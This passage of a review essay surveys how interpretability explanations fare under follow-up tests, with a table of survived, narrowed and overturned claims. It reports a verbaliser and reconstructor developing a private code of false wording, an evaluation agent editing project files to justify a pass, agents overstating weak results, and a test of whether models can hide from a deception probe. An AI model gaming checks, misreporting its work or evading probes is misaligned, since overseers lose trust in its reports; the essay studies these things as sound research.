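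The true share is probably higher, because a control recovered only 28% of the topics known to be in the activations. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. Paraphrasing a description barely changed the score, while hiding its content words lowered it sharply. The score mostly measures whether a description captures the general subject, so it isn't good evidence for any particular detail.

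Dingeto studied small models trained on artificial stories and market scenes, where the correct description is known exactly. In all five runs with standard training, the verbaliser and the reconstructor developed a private code, meaning false wording that the reconstructor nevertheless relied on. In an invented example, the verbaliser might write "mirror" whenever a story contains a key, and the reconstructor might learn to treat "mirror" as "key", so the reconstruction would be excellent even though the description was false.

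A separately trained reconstructor exposed the codes. Reconstruction depended on the coded claims in 53 to 89% of cases with the original reconstructor, but in only 8 to 23% with the separately trained one. Reconstruction with the new one still depended on the true claims, so it wasn't simply a worse reconstructor.

Dingeto addresses this by training the language model itself so that a probe can read chosen facts from its activations, then checking the descriptions against the probe. In a test on a small Pythia model, an adversary replaced true words in a description with false ones, choosing the lies that got the best reconstruction score. This removed about 87% of the penalty that the score would otherwise have imposed. The probe still distinguished lies from true claims with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.51 for a probe on a model without the special training. The method works only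 for facts that the developer selected in advance, and it shows that the model stores a fact but not whether the model uses it.

### Who does the attacking?

Checking other people's explanations takes time, and researchers usually get more credit for a new explanation than for a failed replication. Lan and colleagues point out that much useful criticism already exists in forum posts, chat servers and private messages, where it is easily lost. They propose a public review platform where researchers could add criticisms, replications and partial results to a published study at any time. Experts would turn recurring advice into guidelines, and the platform would record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on.

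Those records could be the most valuable part, because if someone found a flaw like the one in fuzzing, readers could look up every claim that relied on the affected scores. But Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the platform would be of little use without active participants, and they offer no evidence that enough people would take part. They also warn that passing a checklist can make a study seem more rigorous than it is. Agents that rerun papers may eventually do some of the routine work.

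Even motivated critics can miss an error if they share the authors' assumptions. In *Who's the Evil Twin?*, the red and blue teams belonged to the same research project, so they may have had similar ideas about what to hide and where to look. Khan and colleagues used GPT-5.4 and Gemini to judge explanations, including some that those models had written. They took the lower of the two scores to limit favouritism. Both judges could still make the same mistake, so they also compared a sample of the scores with human ratings and found substantial agreement.

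Two opponents can test each other's explanations thoroughly and still overlook a better one. In the dispute over how small networks compute group multiplication, a third team later found a pattern in the weights that both sides had missed. It therefore makes sense to give the data to someone who supports neither side and ask them for a third explanation before the opponents agree on the experiment.

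## How often do explanations survive follow-up?

Nobody yet knows what share of explanations in interpretability research would survive a targeted follow-up. Researchers have counted several related things, such as how often code fails to run, and readers can easily mistake these counts for the rate at which explanations fail.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, came closest to a survey. They compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals with the kind of evidence behind each claim. For roughly half of the claims, a reader could take the wording to mean more than the evidence supports. For example, a patching experiment might show that changing some components changes the output on average, while the researchers claim to have found "the circuit". Joshi and colleagues attribute this more to the field's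 unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings. An overstated claim may still be true, so these results don't show how many claims would fail follow-up.

### Thirty projects and a checklist

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, a group of AI agents that read a study's report, rerun its code and fill in a checklist. In *The Story is Not the Science*, they tried it on 30 interpretability projects. Over 90% failed at least one check of reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one check of coherence, which includes whether the conclusions match the results.

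AI agents had written 20 of the 30 projects. Ten of these were attempts to replicate known findings, such as the indirect-object circuit, and ten explored open questions, such as how a model detects sarcasm. The remaining ten projects were published work by human researchers.

A project counted as a failure if it failed any item on the reproducibility checklist, which has ten items, plus one for projects that include a demonstration. If a project had an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent items, it would pass all ten only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). The real items aren't independent, but the calculation shows that the headline failure rate can be near 90% even when projects pass most of their checks. The human-written projects passed 78.9% of checks on average, and the two groups of agent-written ones passed about 75%.

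Bai and colleagues also ran each evaluation three times and counted an item as failed if it failed any run. An evaluator with a 5% chance of wrongly failing an item in one run would have a 14% chance of doing so at least once in three.

Many of the failures were ordinary software errors, such as missing packages, missing files and arrays of the wrong shape. In the agent-written projects, the agent often fixed these errors a few steps later. Copying a block of code instead of writing a reusable function also counted as a failure, though human experts agreed with the tool's verdicts on that item only 30 to 40% of the time. The most common coherence failure was a lack of error bars or significance tests. All 20 agent-written projects failed this item, compared with 4 of the 10 human-written ones.

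A few failures concern explanations. One agent wrote that its results "strongly" support a circuit that kept −4.2% of the model's performance. Another called its circuit important although ablating it did less damage than ablating random components (0.73 times as much). Seven of the 30 projects failed the item that covers unsupported conclusions, but a project could also fail it by not explaining how it chose a threshold.

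The checklist also asks whether a finding carries over to a new model or new data. This seems closer to a targeted follow-up, but one successful example was enough to pass, and the agent had up to three attempts to find one. No agent-written project failed these items, even though one circuit does worse than random components. Passing them is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is true.

The tool's verdicts matched those of human experts more than 80% of the time. It found 67 of the 87 failures that the experts found, and 51 that they had missed. But only one expert checked each project, and in early runs the tool sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass. The study is good evidence that interpretability code often has problems that a reader of the paper wouldn't notice, but it doesn't measure how often a rival explanation would prove better than the original.

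### Sixteen claims without their papers

In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested three AI systems on claims from 16 recent interpretability papers. Each system received only the claim, without the paper or its code, and had to design and run its own experiment. A new experiment comes closer to testing an explanation because it can fail where the original succeeded.

Three human experts then scored the work. The best system, also called Mechanist, received 87.2% for its use of data, 83.3% for experimental design, 92.2% for execution and 86.5% for analysis. The general coding agent Claude Code scored about 9 to 13 points lower, and an earlier system called AI Scientist scored 31 to 38 points lower.

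These scores measure how well the systems did the experiments, so the 86.5% isn't the share of claims that held. The analysis score depends partly on whether the conclusion agrees with the original paper, but a system could also earn credit by giving a plausible reason for a disagreement. A careful experiment that contradicted the paper could therefore still score well.

Even a list of which claims held would need careful interpretation. In testing one claim, Claude Code used a different steering method from the one the claim called for. It also used a fixed steering strength, whereas Mechanist had chosen the strength on separate data. If steering had then failed to change the model's behaviour, these differences could have been the reason. A success would also be ambiguous, because a system with access to the expected answer can keep adjusting its experiment until it gets that answer.

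### Papers without a test they could fail

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked whether ten well-known papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, probes and related methods state what has to be true for their evidence to support a causal claim. A patching study, for example, assumes that the patch doesn't activate a route that the model normally leaves unused. None of the ten papers had a section on such assumptions, although six discussed them in part. None had a full falsifiability test by Lin and Liu's criteria, but three had a partial one.

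This standard is stricter than it sounds. One of the ten papers is the study that tested GPT-4's descriptions of neurons and found that most did badly. Lin and Liu coded it as having no falsifiability test, even though falsifying explanations was its central concern. They seem to have asked whether a paper tests the assumptions behind its own method, such as the assumption that single neurons are the right units to study.

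Lin and Liu picked the ten papers by hand, and only one person coded them. Even if the sample had been random, finding none in ten would be compatible with a true rate of about 25%.

Two coders checked a second sample of 30 papers and again found none with a dedicated section on assumptions. But they saw only titles, abstracts and details such as the venue. An abstract almost never reveals what sections a paper has, so this result adds very little evidence. The coders also often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions, with agreement of 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

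The audit has stronger evidence that researchers often treat a good score on some measure, such as how well a circuit reproduces a model's output, as if it established the cause. Five of the ten papers did this fully and three in part. In the larger sample, the count was 19 or 26 of 30, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. This helps explain why later tests so often narrow a claim, but a paper that omits a test may still be right.

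### Replications that held

Second Look Research, a group founded to replicate AI safety work, ran a fellowship in 2026 that produced *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs*. It concerns another experiment in the paper on injected thoughts. Lindsey had asked Claude models to write out an unrelated sentence while either thinking or not thinking about a certain word. The word's concept was more strongly present in the activations when the model had been told to think about it.

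The replication found the same gap in all 14 open models it covered, from 270 million to 235 billion parameters. Prompts that only mentioned the word produced a much smaller gap, so the instruction itself seems to matter. The Gemma results were very noisy until the researchers subtracted each model's average activation, a standard correction that uses no information about the concept. They published the results with and without it.

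The measurement held up well. The researchers doubt the effect has anything to do with metacognition, because it appears in models with under a billion parameters and shows no clear trend with model size. They suspect the instruction simply marks the sentence as something to pay attention to, a mechanism Lindsey had also suggested. They haven't tested this, and small and large models could produce the same gap in different ways, so the explanation is still undecided.

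A model that controls its own activations might be able to hide from a deception probe, which would be worrying. When two Qwen models were told to do this while deliberately answering questions wrongly, the probe still worked about as well as before.

Other replications have also reproduced the original measurements. Ronge and colleagues reproduced the basic results on features and steering in Llama, with the reservations described earlier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind used an open-weight model to replicate some of the findings in an Anthropic paper. His replication appears in a collection of commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, whom Anthropic had invited to comment on the paper. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) found further evidence that models' reports about injected thoughts depend on their internal states, but the reports were narrow and sensitive to the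 prompt.

A replication can also succeed without establishing the cause. *Role confusion sounding like the cause is indistinguishable* re-examines a claim that "role confusion", which a probe reads from the activations, causes a model's behaviour. Steering had too little effect to test this, even along a direction built to change the behaviour. Patching changed the behaviour, but so did a random change of the same size. Two other results suggest that the probe reads something incidental. About 95% of the change in activations caused by a text's style lay outside the probe's direction, and the probe stopped predicting behaviour once style was held constant. The author doesn't claim to have ruled the explanation out.

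### The cases so far

The table gives one outcome for each of the main explanations whose follow-ups are covered in this or earlier sections. "Original team" means the people who proposed the explanation also ran the test that decided its outcome.

| Explanation | Tested by | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT keeps track of the board | Others | Survived | Editing the board changed the moves to match |
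| One coffee feature responds to coffee as a subject | Others | Survived | It worked in several languages and in steering |
| Carriers and gates produce Gemma's reports of injected thoughts | Original team | Survived | Resetting the gates prevented most detections |
| Copies of a small network do the same computation in rotated coordinates | Original team | Survived | Undoing the rotation let one autoencoder work on both |
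| Models detect injected thoughts | Others | Narrowed | They may notice only that something is unusual |
| Models recognise which concept a researcher injected | Others | Narrowed | The vector itself makes the word more likely |
| GPT-4's descriptions show what neurons do | Others | Narrowed | They give only a rough idea of when a neuron is active |
| Small networks multiply matrices | Others | Narrowed | Correct but incomplete |
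| Small networks sort operations into cosets | Others | Narrowed | Correct but incomplete |
| Small networks compare arrows | Original team | Narrowed | It held for about half of the networks |
| A circuit finds the indirect object in GPT-2 Small | Others | Narrowed | It has unnecessary parts and probably lacks others |
| Induction heads match a single earlier token | Others | Narrowed | They use more information than that |
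| Frequent evidence keeps a grammatical rule alive | Original team | Narrowed | Removing evidence destroyed rules, but adding it didn't save them |
| Othello-GPT's board has no linear form | Others | Overturned | The labels "mine" and "yours" revealed one |
| A standard probe detects whether a prompt is a test | Others | Overturned | It followed the format |
| Only Claude's training lets a model detect injections | Others | Overturned | Qwen, Llama and Gemma models do it too |
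| Two labelling tasks show that models introspect | Others | Overturned | A simple classifier did as well |
| Features picked from worked solutions represent reasoning | Others | Overturned | Many respond to words such as "wait" |
| A second coffee feature responds to coffee | Others | Overturned | It responds to the letters "coff" |
| Sparse autoencoders find a model's basic units | Others | Overturned | Features were missing, and others split further |
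| Interference makes merged models fail | Others | Overturned | Removing it didn't repair them |
| Larger models are more aware of being tested | Others | Undecided | The trend depends on the wording |
| A probe built from matched prompts reads awareness of testing | Original team | Undecided | The subject of the prompts could explain it |
| The whole model uses the quotation-mark circuit | Others | Undecided | Researchers still disagree |
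| Models control their activations through metacognition | Others | Undecided | Nobody has tested the mechanism |
| Role confusion causes a model's behaviour | Others | Undecided | Random changes had the same effect |

Four explanations survived, nine held in a weaker form, eight lost to a rival explanation and five are undecided. Some of these verdicts are debatable. The claim about basic units could count as narrowed, since a sparse autoencoder of a suitable size may still be useful, and the claim about reasoning features could count as undecided for the features that didn't respond strongly to single words.

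### Corrections without retractions

A search for formal retractions of interpretability papers found none, though it could easily have missed a paper quietly withdrawn from a conference. Seventeen of the explanations in the table were narrowed or overturned, and in 15 of these cases the deciding evidence came from people other than those who proposed the explanation. Someone who reads only the original paper may therefore never learn that its explanation was narrowed or overturned.

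Lin and Liu describe a usual sequence in which a paper makes a causal claim without stating its assumptions, a later paper shows that one of those assumptions can fail, and researchers then treat the problem as a general hazard of the method. For instance, researchers became more careful about patching single directions after the work on misleading patches.

Retraction would be the wrong remedy for most of these cases. Journals retract papers mainly when nobody should rely on the results, and most of the measurements behind the 17 explanations are still valid. For example, GPT-4's descriptions did score as reported, and the indirect-object circuit does recover most of the model's preference under the original test. The absence of retractions is therefore very weak evidence that the explanations are sound.

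Some researchers do correct their own work. Lederman and Mahowald dropped an argument about direct access to internal states from a later version of their paper, and Noël withdrew advice from an earlier draft after a new test. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) includes a register of its superseded claims. The register lists each wrong number next to its replacement, so that nobody accidentally puts the wrong one back into the text as a finding. Keeping such a register takes little work and would make it possible to count corrections.

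Forum posts may not make up for missing follow-up studies. *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, which sets out the plans for the group that became Second Look Research, expresses doubt that outsiders will examine most papers closely enough to find their limits. It also says it may be unreasonable to expect an author with 50 papers to answer every criticism and correct every flaw.

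### Why the table isn't a survival rate

Excluding undecided cases, 4 of 21 explanations (19%) survived intact. This figure isn't a reliable estimate for the field, because researchers don't randomly choose which explanations to test.

Follow-up studies mostly test claims that are famous, doubtful or both. Lindsey's claim about injected thoughts has had at least ten follow-ups, including *Introspection or confusion?* and *Introspection or entropy?*, while most descriptions of single features have had none. Second Look Research planned to choose papers partly for their influence and partly because they seemed unlikely to replicate. This is sensible on a small budget, but it would bias any survival rate calculated from the results.

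Publication adds a second bias. A researcher who tries to overturn a well-known explanation and fails has a less exciting result and may not write it up. Some null results do appear, such as *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama-3.1-405B*, but that one challenged a famous claim rather than supporting it.

An invented example shows how large the combined effect could be. Suppose 60 of 100 published explanations would survive a fair test. Researchers test 6 of those 60 and 20 of the 40 that would fail, since the weaker explanations look more suspicious. Only 6 of the 26 tested explanations survive, or 23%. If half of those six confirmations then go unpublished, readers see 3 survivors among 23 cases, or 13%. A table with a 19% survival rate could therefore come from a field where most explanations are right.

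The survival rate across the field could also be lower than the table suggests. Some explanations may have become famous because they are unusually good, and the thousands that nobody has tested might do worse. Teams that test their own explanations may also choose easier tests. In the table, 2 of the 5 explanations tested by their own team survived, compared with 2 of the 21 tested by others, although these numbers are too small to show much.

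The rows aren't independent either. Six of them concern injected thoughts or other work on introspection, and three concern the same small networks. The count also depends on how one divides a paper into claims. The Othello study contributes one explanation that survived and one that failed, but someone who allowed each paper only one row would have to choose between them.

*Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* compares looking for bad papers to looking for haunted houses, because anyone whose job is to find them will come back with a convincing story. It predicts that most replications will find everything in order apart from a minor issue or two, and that influential papers are rarely just wrong. These predictions predate any results from the group. They conflict with the table less than they seem to, because an experiment can replicate perfectly even if its explanation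 needs to be narrowed.

### Judging one claim at a time

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) argues against relying on a general attitude to the field, which is an easy fallback when there is no survival rate. Potts, a linguist at Stanford, has seen neural networks and reinforcement learning go from unfashionable to central, and thinks it wiser "to proceed claim by claim than to brush aside entire areas". But he also writes that he still can't point to a case where interpretability made a real difference to AI safety, and that when GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people discovered the problem from its behaviour.

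Bayes' rule supports his advice. The formality researcher's follow-up was 4.5 times as likely to succeed if her explanation was true as if it was false. If a survey showed that only 20% of explanations like hers are true, a pass would raise the probability that her explanation was true from 0.20 to 0.53. If the survey showed 60%, a failure would lower it from 0.60 to 0.16. An explanation that passed its test in a field with the 20% rate would therefore deserve much more confidence than one that failed in a field with the 60% rate. Most explanations have not been tested, and a survival rate would be most useful for those.

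### What would give a real rate

To measure how often explanations survive follow-up, researchers would need to sample explanations at random, before knowing which ones look weak. They could draw from the roughly 13,000 papers and blog posts on the mechanisms of AI models that Wang and colleagues collected. The blog posts in that collection come mainly from Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire, so they would have to add forum posts, where much of this work appears. The sample should contain fixed numbers of probe, steering, feature and circuit studies, because a single average could hide large differences between them.

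Two people who won't run the tests should then use a written rule to pick out the main explanation in each paper. This step can go badly when the categories are vague, as it did for Lin and Liu's coders. For each explanation, a separate team would name the most plausible rival, design a targeted follow-up and register the pass mark. The original authors could object to the design at this stage but not after seeing the results. Each experiment would also need a positive control.

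Each study should get two scores, one for whether the original measurement reproduces and one for whether the explanation survived, was narrowed, was overturned or remains undecided. The count should include every explanation in the sample, even those with missing code or a failed control. Otherwise, the survival rate would describe only the studies that were easy to test.

If some cases stayed undecided, the survival rate could only be given as a range. For example, if 30 of 100 explanations survived, 25 were narrowed, 20 were overturned and 25 stayed undecided, the share that would survive intact would be between 30% and 55%. Chance variation in the sample would widen this range. The margin of error on a simple percentage is about 10 points either way with 100 explanations, and about 24 points with 16, the number of claims in the Mechanist study.

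Surveying how often explanations survive follow-up would be slow but feasible. Experts in Bai and colleagues' study took an average of 3.35 hours to check one human-written project, so checking 100 would take about 335 hours, not counting time to design new experiments. AI agents took about an hour per project and could do much of the rerunning. Choosing a good rival for each explanation would be harder, and weak rivals would inflate the survival rate.
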